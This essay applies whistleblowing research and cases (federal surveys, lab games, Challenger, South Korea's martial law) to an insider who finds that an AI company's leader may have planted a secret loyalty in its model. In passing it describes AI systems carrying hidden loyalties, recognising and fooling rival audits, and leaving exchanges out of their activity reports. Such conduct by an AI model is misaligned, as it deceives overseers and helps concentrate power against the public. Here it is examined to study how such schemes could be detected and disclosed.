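In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019), Dungan, Young and Waytz looked for the same trade-off in the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees. Of the 42,020 people who answered, 3,770 had seen wrongdoing. Of those, 1,764 (47%) told somebody with the authority to act and 1,312 did nothing. The analysis of actual reporting uses only these two groups, because the rest had told only friends or colleagues, or gave unclear answers.

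Dungan and colleagues reduced 147 survey questions to 14 factors and put them into one model, which estimates how each factor relates to reporting with the other 13 held constant. One factor, Concern for Others, comes from statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Another, Loyalty, measures how much worries about harming colleagues or the agency would affect the decision to report.

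The model gives an odds ratio for each factor, the number that multiplies the odds of reporting when someone's score on that factor rises by one point. Of the people in the model, 57% reported, so the last column shows how one extra point would change the chance of reporting for someone who started at 57%.

| Factor | Odds ratio | Chance of reporting after one extra point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern for Others | 1.32 | 64% |
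| Understanding of the bodies that handle reports | 1.16 | 61% |
| Belief that the organisation is fair | 1.13 | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 (no reliable effect) | 57% |
| Satisfaction with leaders | 0.98 (no reliable effect) | 57% |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Importance placed on protection and anonymity | 0.85 | 53% |
| Doubts about the proof or seriousness | 0.83 | 53% |

Concern for Others has the largest association, although the rows aren't strictly comparable because the answer scales had four points for some factors and five for others. The association persisted when Dungan and colleagues accounted for years of service, education and supervisory status, and again when they accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. The association with loyalty was weaker, and it fell just short of significance once they included frequency and cost.

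These results count against premise 5 because concern for society at large was associated with reporting even though hardly anyone could have had a particular victim in mind. About 60% of the cases the employees had seen were waste, which harms taxpayers in general, and very few involved a danger to health or safety.

There is reason to be cautious about this evidence. The employees took the survey after they had made their decisions, and those who reported wrongdoing may have come to see themselves as people who put society first. One statement used to measure Concern for Others is about being willing to defend other people's rights at the risk of ridicule, which almost describes a whistleblower. The Loyalty factor also includes worry about being seen as disloyal, which is partly fear for oneself.

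Dungan and colleagues tried to deal with the first problem in a second study. They asked 150 working people about the same 14 factors before mentioning whistleblowing, and then asked how likely they would be to report unethical behaviour at work. Only Concern for Others and Loyalty predicted the answers. But a hypothetical question carries no threat of reprisal, so it's unsurprising that fear of reprisal did not predict them.

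Participants in the second study also rated how important each factor would be to someone else's decision. They ranked Concern for Others ninth and Loyalty eleventh of the 14, and put protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and a fair organisation at the top. Someone who expects insiders to keep quiet about a power grab may likewise be underrating how much others care about the public. In Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, Dungan says that organisations concentrate on raising the benefits of reporting and neglect the moral conflict that employees face.

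That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because none of the 14 factors measured whether employees expected a report to achieve anything. In other surveys, observers who stayed silent gave doubt that reporting would achieve anything as a main reason. Concern for the public might appear to matter less in a model that included this expectation.

Of the 1,764 employees who reported, 359 went outside their agency, and neither moral concern reliably predicted which ones did. People who thought their organisation fair, or who had learned from it how to report and what their rights were, more often stayed with internal channels. Concern for the public may therefore lead an insider to report a power grab without making her more likely to go to a regulator or a journalist. Good training on how to report might even lead her to take her concerns to the people she suspects.

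### How abstract thinking could widen loyalty

A person can be loyal to a team, a company, a country and humanity at once, so loyalty can favour disclosure. The fairness-loyalty trade-off assumes that it always favours silence. Waytz and colleagues suggested presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, a phrase from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Some whistleblowers describe their choice this way, including Sophie Zhang, who felt caught between Facebook and "the world as a whole".

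Van Houwelingen and colleagues asked what makes one loyalty outweigh the other. Their answer uses construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks about a situation. For example, a person can think of analysing a dataset concretely, as comparing numbers, or abstractly, as identifying trends. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space or socially, or that may never happen.

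According to this argument, abstract thinking puts things into broad categories, so a person who thinks abstractly has her country or humanity in mind more than the colleague at the next desk. People who care about loyalty tend to serve whichever group is most on their minds. Reporting usually helps the wider group at the expense of the narrower one, so abstract thinking should make loyal people more willing to report. It should have less effect on people who care mainly about fairness, because they apply the same rules whichever group they have in mind.

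If this is right, part of the pessimistic argument supports the opposite conclusion. A power grab lies in the future and may never happen, so an insider is likely to think about it abstractly. That might weaken her sympathy for individuals, but it would also bring to mind the public she could be loyal to.

The first study tested the idea with the 393 people mentioned earlier. They filled in a questionnaire measuring how abstractly they think about work, wrote about loyalty or fairness, and then judged whether a fellow worker's survey answers were trustworthy enough to use. The answers were obviously false, and the invented worker claimed to have lied for the sake of other workers. Among people who had written about loyalty, those who scored one standard deviation higher on abstract thinking judged the answers 0.16 standard deviations more harshly on average. Among those who had written about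 fairness, the more abstract thinkers were slightly less harsh, but this could easily be chance.

The second study varied distance directly. Its 192 participants were told that the sloppy worker had failed to write out the numbers either 24 hours or 12 months earlier, and they rated from 1 to 7 how far the worker had broken the site's rules.

| | Offence 24 hours ago | Offence 12 months ago |
| --- | --- | --- |
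| After writing about loyalty | 4.44 | 5.09 |
| After writing about fairness | 5.41 | 4.76 |

As van Houwelingen and colleagues predicted, the loyalty group was harsher on the distant offence. They hadn't predicted that the fairness group would be harsher on the recent one, by the same amount. One possible explanation they give is that a recent offence provokes stronger feelings, which may prompt people who care about fairness to act. Averaged over both groups, distance made no difference, with a mean of about 4.93 for each offence. On these figures, abstraction would help or hurt disclosure depending on whether the person who found the evidence cared more about loyalty or fairness.

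The statistics are also weaker than they look. The overall pattern, in which distance had opposite effects on the two groups, was significant on a two-sided test (p = 0.012). The differences within each row were significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in one direction and so halves the p-value. On a two-sided test, both p-values would be a little over 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A one-sided test is also hard to justify for the fairness group, since the researchers had expected no effect there.

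To look for the mechanism, the third study measured how abstractly 355 people thought, how much they valued loyalty and how strongly they identified with their community, their country and all humanity. The participants then read about a political aide with damaging information about a politician, and a researcher whose lab used questionable methods, and rated how acceptable it would be to report or stay silent.

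More abstract thinkers identified somewhat more with humanity, and among people who valued loyalty highly, those who identified with humanity approved more of whistleblowing. But this indirect link was very weak. Among these loyal people, thinking one standard deviation more abstractly went with only about 0.03 standard deviations more approval by this route. Abstract thinking had almost no direct correlation with approval (0.04). In a power grab, the group that matters is the country, and the link between abstract thinking and identifying with one's country just missed statistical significance. The study was also purely correlational, as van Houwelingen and colleagues acknowledge.

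Even if all three results are sound, the situations were very different from an AI company. The participants were strangers online, with nothing to lose, judging a lone offender who had wasted a researcher's time. In the second study, the "whistleblowing" was a single rating of whether someone had broken the rules. Van Houwelingen and colleagues acknowledge that real whistleblowers need more initiative and face much greater personal risk, and that people may respond differently when a whole group is guilty.

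The distance in time was also of the wrong kind for testing the pessimistic argument. A reporter can no longer prevent a year-old offence but can be fairly sure that it happened. In a power grab, the harm is still in the future, while the engineer's evidence may be only an hour old. Her colleagues are in the same building, and her concern for an abstract public may have to compete with her ties to people she has lunch with, such as the person who trained the model.

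Wider loyalty can also favour silence. Van Houwelingen and colleagues expect abstract thinking to make people less willing to report when reporting would hurt the larger group. A chief executive planning a takeover might tell those around him that he is protecting the country from a foreign rival, or humanity from other companies' AI. An employee who believed him would think that keeping quiet served the larger group, and thinking more abstractly would strengthen that belief. Whether wider loyalty leads to disclosure would then depend on what she thinks is good for humanity, which her employer has plenty of opportunity to influence.

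### Colleagues as shield and brake

Most employees feel closer to their team than to their company, and the team's effect on their willingness to speak up depends on whether the wrongdoer belongs to it. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) used the same federal survey to compare wrongdoing by members of the observer's workgroup with wrongdoing by people elsewhere in government. They measured workgroup cohesion by how strongly respondents agreed that a spirit of cooperation and teamwork existed in their unit. Their sample was 2,901 employees who knew of wrongdoing, 54% of whom had reported it.

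| Wrongdoer | Predicted reporting in the least cohesive groups | Predicted reporting in the most cohesive groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the workgroup | 61% | 48% |
| Outside the workgroup | 42% | 59% |

Bergemann and Aven think members of close-knit groups protect one another and see reporting as betrayal. When the wrongdoer is an outsider, the same closeness helps the whistleblower, because she expects colleagues to vouch for her and object if anyone retaliates.

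Reporting a colleague could itself weaken a team's cohesion, which would produce the pattern in the first row of the table even if cohesion had no effect on reporting. To check, Bergemann and Aven removed people who had faced disapproval or reprisals after reporting, and separately looked only at people whose reports had stayed anonymous. The pattern held both times. It also appeared in an experiment in which 294 working people read about a close or a divided team and a wrongdoer inside or outside it, although they only said what they would do.

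Bergemann and Aven report that 51% of the wrongdoing in the survey occurred inside the observer's workgroup, but Dungan and colleagues, using the same data, report almost 99%. The larger figure may also include wrongdoing elsewhere in the agency. If it covered only the workgroup, Bergemann and Aven would have had almost no outside cases to compare.

Their finding applies differently to different people at an AI company. An engineer on a friendly safety team that had no part in the scheme is in the bottom row, where a close team makes reporting more likely. Someone in the chief executive's inner circle is in the top row, where closeness makes reporting less likely, and a secret project tends to bring such a circle closer. Bergemann and Aven also expect group loyalty to deter reporting if even one of several wrongdoers belongs to the group. A single participant on the safety team could therefore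 give the scheme some protection, as long as the rest of the team knew that person was involved.

### Anger at a known wrongdoer

The insider can probably name the perpetrator of a power grab, so the insider's strong feelings could be about the perpetrator instead of an identified victim. This seems to be the most direct challenge to premise 5.

*The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, by Blanke and Twardawski, describes a game in which Small and Loewenstein found that players punished identified wrongdoers more harshly. Each player could share money with the group, which benefited everyone, or keep it, which earned that player more but left the others with less. Players who had shared could then spend some of their own money to punish one who hadn't. In some cases the researchers had already determined which selfish player this was, and in others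 they had not.

Players learned nothing meaningful about offenders from their identification, but the players' anger statistically accounted for the extra punishment of identified offenders. Small and Loewenstein concluded that people feel any emotion, kind or hostile, more strongly towards an identified person than an unidentified one.

Anger of this kind would give the insider a reason to stop a power grab even if she felt nothing for its future victims, and that reason wouldn't depend on the size of the harm. She would probably be angry at the right person, since very few people at an AI company could order a secret loyalty. But she could be wrong, because an order logged from the chief executive's office might have come from an assistant or a rival.

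But the players in that game were victims of the selfish behaviour, and people who only observe an offence may react differently. In the studies that Blanke and Twardawski review, observers were often more lenient towards identified offenders. They punished them less for minor offences such as littering, and gave less support to disciplinary action against an identified person accused of sexual harassment. In one of Kogut's experiments, people who took the victim's perspective wanted to punish an identified offender more, while those who took the offender's perspective wanted to punish him less.

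Blanke and Twardawski propose that an identified offender makes victims angrier but gives observers someone to understand and pity. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the earlier studies, but it is not yet a finding, because they proposed it in a plan for an experiment before collecting any data. Some of those earlier studies may also prove as fragile as the ones on identified victims.

On this view, how angry an insider gets depends on whether she sees herself as a victim. An engineer who discovers a planned coup stands to lose her vote along with everyone else, but she hasn't lost it yet. She has a better claim to be a victim of deception, if the company used her work for a purpose it hid from her. That wrong has already happened, and she knows who did it. People whom the leaders have personally deceived may therefore be more likely to report than people who only come across the evidence.

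The pessimist can also reply that the engineer may admire the leader responsible. Many people join a company because they believe in its founder, and he may have made them rich. If Small and Loewenstein are right that identifying someone strengthens whatever feeling is already there, the engineer could be more forgiving of a culprit she admires than of an unknown one. Their theory would then predict silence for the same reason that it predicted anger in the game.

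The evidence on admiration is thin. In the federal survey, satisfaction with leaders was not reliably associated with actual reporting, but the questions covered feedback from supervisors and contentment with managers, which are far from devotion to a founder. Theranos is a closer parallel. Erika Cheung testified that she had been star-struck by Elizabeth Holmes, but she still reported the company, though only after quitting.

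Admiration for a leader may have most of its effect before an insider considers reporting. An engineer who trusts the chief executive will more readily believe an innocent explanation for an odd log file, and she may never become angry. She would probably have looked harder if the file had implicated a manager she disliked.

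## Harm that has not happened yet

Premise 4, that a power grab has no victim to picture, combines two features of the harm that can occur separately. The harm lies in the future, and nobody can yet identify the people who will suffer it.

| | Victims identified | Victims not identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm already done | Passengers who died in the two 737 MAX crashes | People whom Volkswagen's exhaust fumes made ill |
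| Harm still to come | Crew of the space shuttle Challenger, the night before launch | Future passengers on the aircraft that worried Pierson in June 2018 |

The potential victims of a planned power grab seem to be like Pierson's future passengers, who could not yet be identified. Challenger is the best case for judging how much of the difficulty comes only from the harm being in the future, because the engineers who feared a disaster knew exactly who would be on board.

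### Challenger: known victims and a predicted harm

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that he inspected the boosters from a January 1985 flight and found that hot gas had blown past the main seals in two joints, blackening the grease between them and the backup seals. He reported this to his superiors. NASA already knew of the danger, and had listed the O-rings as "Criticality 1" parts since December 1982. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* explains that this meant a part had no backup and its failure could cause the loss of the vehicle or lives.

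On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. In the text the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he objected to the policy of flying "without fear of failure" while the company studied the problem. He warned that if a main seal failed in one of these joints, it would be a "jump ball" (a toss-up) whether the joint held. If it didn't, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order", by which he meant the loss of human life. He couldn't have said whose lives, because the joint could fail on any future flight.

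By the evening of 27 January 1986 the victims had become identifiable. Seven people, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, were due to board Challenger the next morning. The overnight forecast was 18 °F (−8 °C), and Thiokol's engineers wanted no launch below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Boisjoly pressed his case much harder than he had in July, but the cold gave him a new reason. In *Telecon Meeting*, he says the memory of the damaged hardware from the previous January drove him. His account of the evening never mentions the astronauts, but he wrote it later and mainly about the engineering, so he may well have been thinking of them too.

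The engineers had less than an hour to prepare their slides for a teleconference with NASA. NASA's managers asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern. He couldn't, because he didn't have enough data and had been trying to get more since October. Larry Mulloy, one of the NASA managers, judged the data inconclusive. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private break, during which Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened joints in front of them and told them to look. They didn't respond. The general manager told Lund, who had received the memo six months earlier, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted to recommend the launch, and NASA accepted at once.

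Boisjoly's main complaint is that the engineers had to prove that night that it was unsafe to fly, when NASA normally made contractors prove that it was safe. Nobody could have demanded this of them after a crash. Their prediction had not been enough to stop the launch, and the next morning he told his boss he hoped the shuttle would come back with its seals burned almost through, so that somebody with authority would stop the flights.

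Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff and all seven people aboard died. The timing surprised even the engineers who had expected trouble. Experts had told them that a leak would make the boosters explode at ignition, so when they did not, Bob Ebeling, watching beside Boisjoly, whispered that they had just dodged a bullet.

Boisjoly testified to the Rogers Commission on 14 and 25 February 1986, according to the commission's hearing record, and his memo became part of the evidence. Before the launch, he had warned his managers and, in the teleconference, NASA. NASA was outside the company and could have stopped the launch, but he spoke to it as part of Thiokol's official team. Nothing in his account suggests that he tried to reach the crew or the press. He had little time to do so that night, but six months had passed since he wrote the memo. He knew who would die if he was right,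 but the obstacle was still that he couldn't prove anyone would die.

### Distance in time

Psychologists have tested whether people find a wrong less serious when it is further in the future, and the results conflict. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging Near and Distant Virtue and Vice*, found that people judged offensive acts more harshly when they imagined them happening in the distant future. They suggested that distance encourages abstract thinking, which favours moral principles over mitigating details. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal Levels and Moral Judgment*, found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) repeated the experiments with larger samples in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* and found no systematic effect of distance in time.

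Future harm may even move people more than past harm. In *When the Future Feels Worse Than the Past* (2010), Eugene Caruso reported seven studies in which people judged a bad deed more negatively when it was in the future than when it was equally far in the past. He thought this was because people feel more strongly about future events.

None of this suggests that an insider would excuse a coup because it was a few years away. The greater difficulty is probably that she has to work out for herself what the wrongdoer will do, whereas researchers tell participants this in such experiments.

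### What the insider cannot know

Boisjoly only had to predict how a rubber O-ring would behave in the cold. An engineer who finds that a model treats the chief executive's office differently from everyone else has to infer what the chief executive intends to do with it. The chief executive may not know, and if he so far wants only a little more power, he could sincerely deny planning a coup.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much one clue is worth. Suppose that one AI company in a thousand has a secret loyalty in its model. Suppose also that a log file like the engineer's would turn up at 90% of those companies, and, for innocent reasons, at 2% of the others. The chance that she has found a secret loyalty is then

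(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%.

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise this to about 67%. The figures are invented, but a clue that looks damning may well have an innocent explanation whenever the wrongdoing is rare.

Near and Miceli's account, as simplified earlier, left this doubt out. If *q* is the chance that the insider's suspicion is right, it becomes

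push to disclose = (*q* × chance that disclosure works × value of stopping the wrongdoing) − (chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation) − ((1 − *q*) × cost of a false accusation).

With the figures used earlier for statistical victims (a 20% chance of success, a value of 100 and an expected loss from retaliation of 15), an insider who was certain had a push of 5. If she puts the harm of accusing innocent people at 20, she needs to be about 88% sure before the push becomes positive, and two clues would not make her that sure.

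An insider could wait for more evidence before disclosing. Waiting made some sense for Boisjoly in 1985, because each returning shuttle brought back seals to inspect, although each flight put another crew at risk. In a power grab, the evidence is likely to improve as the leaders gain control, but the people she might tell also become less able to act. If waiting six months raised her confidence from 67% to 95% but cut the chance that disclosure works from 20% to 5%, the chance that she was right and disclosure worked would fall from about 13% to 5%.

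She doesn't have to accuse anyone of planning a coup, though. If the model's activity reports leave out its exchanges with the chief executive's office, somebody has already misled the safety team, and she can show this without knowing why. Reporting this takes less proof and risks a less serious false accusation. But the smaller wrong also sounds less urgent, and a manager can close the matter by correcting the reports.

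### The arrest list in South Korea

An insider could picture the victims of a power grab as the officials its leaders would remove, the opponents they would arrest, colleagues who resist, and herself. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, an insider had the names of intended victims. That insider's position was similar, although the leader was a president and not the head of a company.

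President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers voted to end it. Hong Jang-won was then first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service (NIS). He says that Yoon telephoned him that night and told him to help the military's counterintelligence command and "round them all up". Yoon admits the call but denies ordering arrests. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hong Jang-won Testifies at Constitutional Court*, Hong testified that he didn't know whom Yoon meant until he spoke to Yeo In-hyeong, the head of that command. Yeo read out a list and asked for help tracking the people on it. Hong remembers 14 to 16 names.

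They included the Speaker of the Assembly, the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung, the leader of Yoon's own party, a former chief justice and a broadcaster. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Yeo gave a list of about 15 people to the national police chief too. When the chief asked about a name he didn't recognise, Yeo said it was the judge who had acquitted Lee.

| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
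| 3 December, 10:53 p.m. | Yoon telephones Hong |
| About 11 p.m. | Yeo reads out the names |
| 4 December, about 4:27 a.m. | Martial law ends |
| 5 December, about 4 p.m. | Hong learns that Yoon has ordered his dismissal |
| 6 December | Hong tells the chairman of the Assembly's Intelligence Committee |

The names seem to have turned Hong against the plan. He told a parliamentary committee that he had liked Yoon and wanted to do whatever he asked, but that the list "was something I could not bear", according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of 'politician arrest' note* (2025). He testified that he thought "Is he insane?" and stopped writing down the names partway through.

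But the reasons he gave were about the country. He asked whether it wasn't wrong for the Republic of Korea to do this, and he told lawmakers that such arrests would make Seoul no different from Pyongyang, NK News reported. He may have had sympathy for the people on the list, but he didn't describe any of them as someone he feared for. The names also showed what Yoon wanted. "Round them all up" is vague, but the Speaker's name on a list of people to arrest leaves little doubt. An identified victim can therefore make disclosure more likely by providing evidence, even if the insider feels no more for that person than for the public.

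The timing gives less support to the idea that names prompt disclosure. Hong went to the Assembly two and a half days after he heard the names, when the troops had withdrawn and Yoon had ordered his dismissal. He says that he raised the arrests with the NIS director, Cho Tae-yong, the night he heard them, and that Cho replied "Let's discuss this tomorrow morning", according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS 1st Deputy Director*. The agency insisted that he told nobody there until the morning of 6 December. Either way, he is not known to have told anyone outside the agency during the roughly five and a half hours when the people on the list were in most danger. A warning might have added little, since the country was watching the soldiers on television.

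Hong's own treatment may have mattered as much as theirs. He said Yoon dismissed him for refusing to carry out the order. Cho said he had recommended replacing Hong because Hong had made remarks that undermined the agency's political neutrality, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Advisor Oh Horyong, Director of the National Intelligence Service*. By the time Hong spoke, he was therefore one of the identified victims, with a grievance and less to lose professionally. He also had a much better chance of being heard, because the Assembly was to hold its first vote on impeaching Yoon the next day. The dates don't show which of these led him to speak.

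Even with names, Hong had trouble proving what had happened. Cho told the Constitutional Court that there were four versions of Hong's note, and security cameras showed Hong in his office at a time when he claimed to have been near Cho's residence. Hong admitted a slight error of memory. A district court later acquitted Cho of failing to report the arrest order to the Assembly, because he might have taken what Hong told him for a rumour, according to The Korea Herald's *Ex-spy chief gets 18 months for perjury over Yoon's martial law*. The appeal court found Hong's testimony credible. The Korea Times's *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Cho's conviction for falsely claiming that Yoon gave no arrest orders, and that courts at every level cleared him of failing to report.

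In August 2026, on the same day that the appeal court accepted Hong's testimony, a special prosecutor indicted him for taking part in the insurrection, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The prosecutor alleges that after the declaration Hong told staff to set up contacts with the counterintelligence command and the police. Hong denies this, and an earlier special counsel had cleared him. He may have helped with part of the plan on the same night that he found the list unbearable. But if the allegation is false, it shows the risk of disclosing a plot from close to its centre, where almost everyone who knows enough to disclose it could also be a suspect.

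Hong heard the names only because Yeo needed the spy agency to find the people. A company leader whose AI systems could track people and direct the arrests would have no reason to tell anyone the names.

### When a victim would appear in a quiet takeover

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The scenario follows the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, from July 2027. It assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. If AI itself doesn't take over, the team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator range from 2% to 20%.

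| Stage | Whom an insider could pick out as a victim | What an insider could disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2027: the chief executive plans with an AI that keeps no logs | Nobody | Nothing, since no other person knows |
| August 2027: a few employees unwittingly give him the access he needs, and AI copies plant the secret loyalty | The employees he has deceived | An odd request for access |
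| Rest of 2027: a government committee takes over the company's decisions | Committee members, whose authority is partly an illusion | Records from August, if any survive |
| Early 2028: the government shuts down rival projects | Rival chief executives | Suspicions that official tests contradict |
| After the 2028 election: he replaces the president's advisers one by one | The advisers | Perhaps a great deal, but he already holds the power |

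Insiders have little chance to picture a victim while they can still stop the takeover. Humans are best placed to interfere in August 2027, when the chief executive asks "a few submissive employees" on the security and alignment teams to grant him access. He says he needs it for a secret investigation into insider threats, which is plausible because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. Anyone who reported the request would fear exposing a real investigation. The chief executive also hasn't decided to seize power yet, since he wants to have the loyal AIs before deciding whether and how to use them.

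The rival chief executives are the first prominent victims, and they complain loudly. They insist that their own AIs audit OpenBrain's, but by then its system can recognise the tests and fool them. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that secret loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if one project has a significant technological advantage. Officials dismiss the rivals' suspicions as envy, which is partly true. When the advisers lose their posts, an insider could name each one, but by then the people she would report to answer to the chief executive.

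This is one invented story, and Kastner chose a takeover with little visible harm. He expects a chief executive to avoid a military coup because even one aided by a superintelligent AI would cause turmoil. A more violent or hurried attempt would have victims earlier, and if catching them required human help, someone like Hong might hear their names.

Colleagues who resist are the victims most likely to appear early enough for a disclosure to stop the power grab. In a variant that Kastner mentions in a footnote, the chief executive sidelines the likeliest whistleblowers before bringing loyal employees into the plot. The sidelined employees would lose their posts early in the scheme, and their coworkers would know them by name. The harm to each is small compared with a coup, and the company could call it an ordinary reorganisation, but someone who had worked with them could judge that claim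 better than any outsider.

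## What the public can see, and how many others know

An insider who discovers a power grab also has to consider how the public will judge her and whether any of her colleagues know what she knows. Even if she cares about a coup as much as about a faulty blood test, she might expect less thanks for exposing it or be more willing to leave it to someone else. The pessimistic conclusion could therefore hold even if premises 2 and 3 are false.

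### An experiment with an audience

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a game with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to test whether whistleblowers care what the public will think of them. In each session, six people played members of the public, and the others formed firms of one manager and two employees. Before the main part of the game, the members of each firm did puzzles for shared earnings, to build some loyalty.

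1. The employees solve sums for money. Each correct answer also adds to a fund that the manager and employees share.
2. The manager can double the fund honestly, by solving at least eight of twelve harder problems, or by "breaking the law", which takes $1 from each of the six members of the public.
3. Each employee says whether she would report a manager who broke the law. A report costs her $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public gets nothing back.

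The employees therefore profit from the crime. The researchers acted on only one randomly chosen employee's answer per firm, so that neither employee could leave the job to the other.

In some sessions, Butler and colleagues gave whistleblowers $5, which turned the cost of whistleblowing into a gain. In some, members of the public could send a whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The public knew in some sessions that a manager's crime cost them money, while in others they learned only whether a manager had broken the law. Employees always knew how much the public knew.

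In all versions, every crime cost six people a dollar each. Only the public's awareness of the harm changed, so this tests the effect of the audience, not of identified victims. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| No reward, faces | 9% | 18% |
| Reward, no faces | 59% | 21% |
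| Reward, faces | 40% | 57% |

Across all sessions, Butler and colleagues estimate that the prospect of being judged by the public lowered reporting by 16 percentage points when the public was unaware of the harm, and raised it by 16 points when the public was aware. They think employees expect people who know they have lost money to see a whistleblower as a hero, and people who don't know to see a snitch.

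The evidence for this is weaker than the estimate suggests, since each figure in the table comes from only 20 to 34 employees. When the public was unaware, the fall in reporting was statistically significant only when the sessions with and without a reward were pooled. When the public was aware, reporting rose only if there was a reward. Part of that rise comes from the strangely low figure of 21%, compared with 59% for the same reward when the public was unaware. Butler and colleagues can only guess at the reason. Perhaps payment spoils the satisfaction of standing up for people who know they are victims.

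An insider who exposes a planned coup probably can't count on a reward, so the rows without a reward are the most relevant to her. In those rows, reporting was slightly lower with the faces, whether or not the public knew of the harm, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

Some people may not care about the audience. In an earlier version of their paper, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) reported that only left-leaning participants responded to the prospect of judgment. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment at a university where most participants leaned right.

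The employees also misjudged the public. Overall, 63% of the public sent whistleblowers a smile, 4% sent a frown, and the rest sent a neutral face or nothing. When there was no reward, 72% of those who were unaware of the harm smiled, compared with 39% of those who knew about it. Butler and colleagues suggest that people who knew they had lost money may have blamed the whistleblower as a member of the firm, or used the faces to show their mood. The fear of looking like a snitch was therefore largely unfounded in the laboratory, but people who have that fear will still act on it.

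### A harm that sounds far-fetched

Butler and colleagues describe the influence of an audience with a simple formula. Suppose *a* is the chance that the public will approve of the insider's report, and *s* is how much she cares about its opinion. Approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, so on average the audience adds

*s* × (2*a* − 1)

to the value of reporting, and takes the same amount away from the value of keeping quiet. If she expects approval with a chance of 80%, the audience adds 0.6*s*. If she expects it with a chance of 30%, the audience subtracts 0.4*s*. Caring about public opinion therefore makes her more likely to speak only if she thinks approval is more likely than not.

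The public may not clearly see the harm in a power grab, which could count against an insider who discloses it. Butler and colleagues suggest that Americans are divided over Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about US surveillance, perhaps because the harm he revealed was "diffuse, distant and difficult to quantify". They offer this as an illustration, not a finding, and later list his case among those with clearly visible harm because it involved national security. It's therefore hard to say which real harms count as visible.

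They also asked participants about four real whistleblowers. Approval was highest for the one at Tenet, a healthcare company, and lowest for the one at Enron, where the harm from misleading accounts was the hardest to see. That fits their theory, but the cases differ in many other ways, including that the Tenet whistleblower received a reward and the Enron one didn't.

The unaware public in the experiment at least accepted that the manager had broken the law. People who hear that a chief executive is preparing to take over the country may not believe that any law has been broken, because the accusation sounds like the plot of a film. Hong Jang-won's account was easier for South Koreans to believe because they had already watched the soldiers on television.

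A disclosure that stops a coup early also prevents the events that would best show it was justified. After Stuart Johnson disclosed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, regulators could still measure the cars' emissions. After an insider stopped a coup, the public would have only a strange log file and the chief executive's denials. If she foresees this, she may expect that people will never come to agree with her.

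The public will also wonder why she spoke. People most often guess that a whistleblower wanted to help others or do the right thing, but some suspect that she wanted something for herself or meant to hurt her employer. They judge her motives partly by whom she tells. In scenario experiments in Germany, readers thought best of a hospital doctor who reported a colleague's false billing to the compliance department, a little less of one who told the authorities, and much less of one who told a newspaper. They rated the doctor who told the newspaper only slightly above one who kept quiet, partly because they more readily suspected him of wanting to do harm. They might have judged him differently had they known whether he had tried the compliance department first.

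An insider whose own leaders are the suspects may have to disclose by a route that makes her look worse. People who don't believe in the danger will also find her motive puzzling. They won't see protecting the public as an explanation, so they may suspect a grudge or a wish for attention instead. No experiment has tested this reaction with a harm that the audience finds far-fetched.

Butler and colleagues recommended in 2017 that the law shield whistleblowers from public and media scrutiny when the harm a crime does to society is hard to see. For a power grab, this would favour a confidential report to a regulator or legislator over a newspaper story. If an insider does go public, people would probably understand the smaller wrong, that the company misled its own safety team, more easily than a planned coup.

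### Leaving it to someone else

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an epileptic seizure during an experiment. Participants who believed others were also witnessing it were less likely to call for help than those who thought they were alone. Psychologists call this the bystander effect and often explain it by diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness feels less obliged to act when somebody else could.

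*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect among whistleblowers. One player proposed how to divide a pot of money among a group. Insiders knew the size of the pot and outsiders didn't, and an insider could blow the whistle at some cost to herself. When the pot was small, she had a selfish reason to do so, because outsiders might otherwise reject a small offer that was actually fair. When the pot was large, only concern for the outsiders could explain speaking up.

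Close to 60% of insiders blew the whistle when nobody else could, whatever the size of the pot. When a second insider could also do so, the share fell to 20% if only altruism could motivate them, but did not fall if self-interest could.

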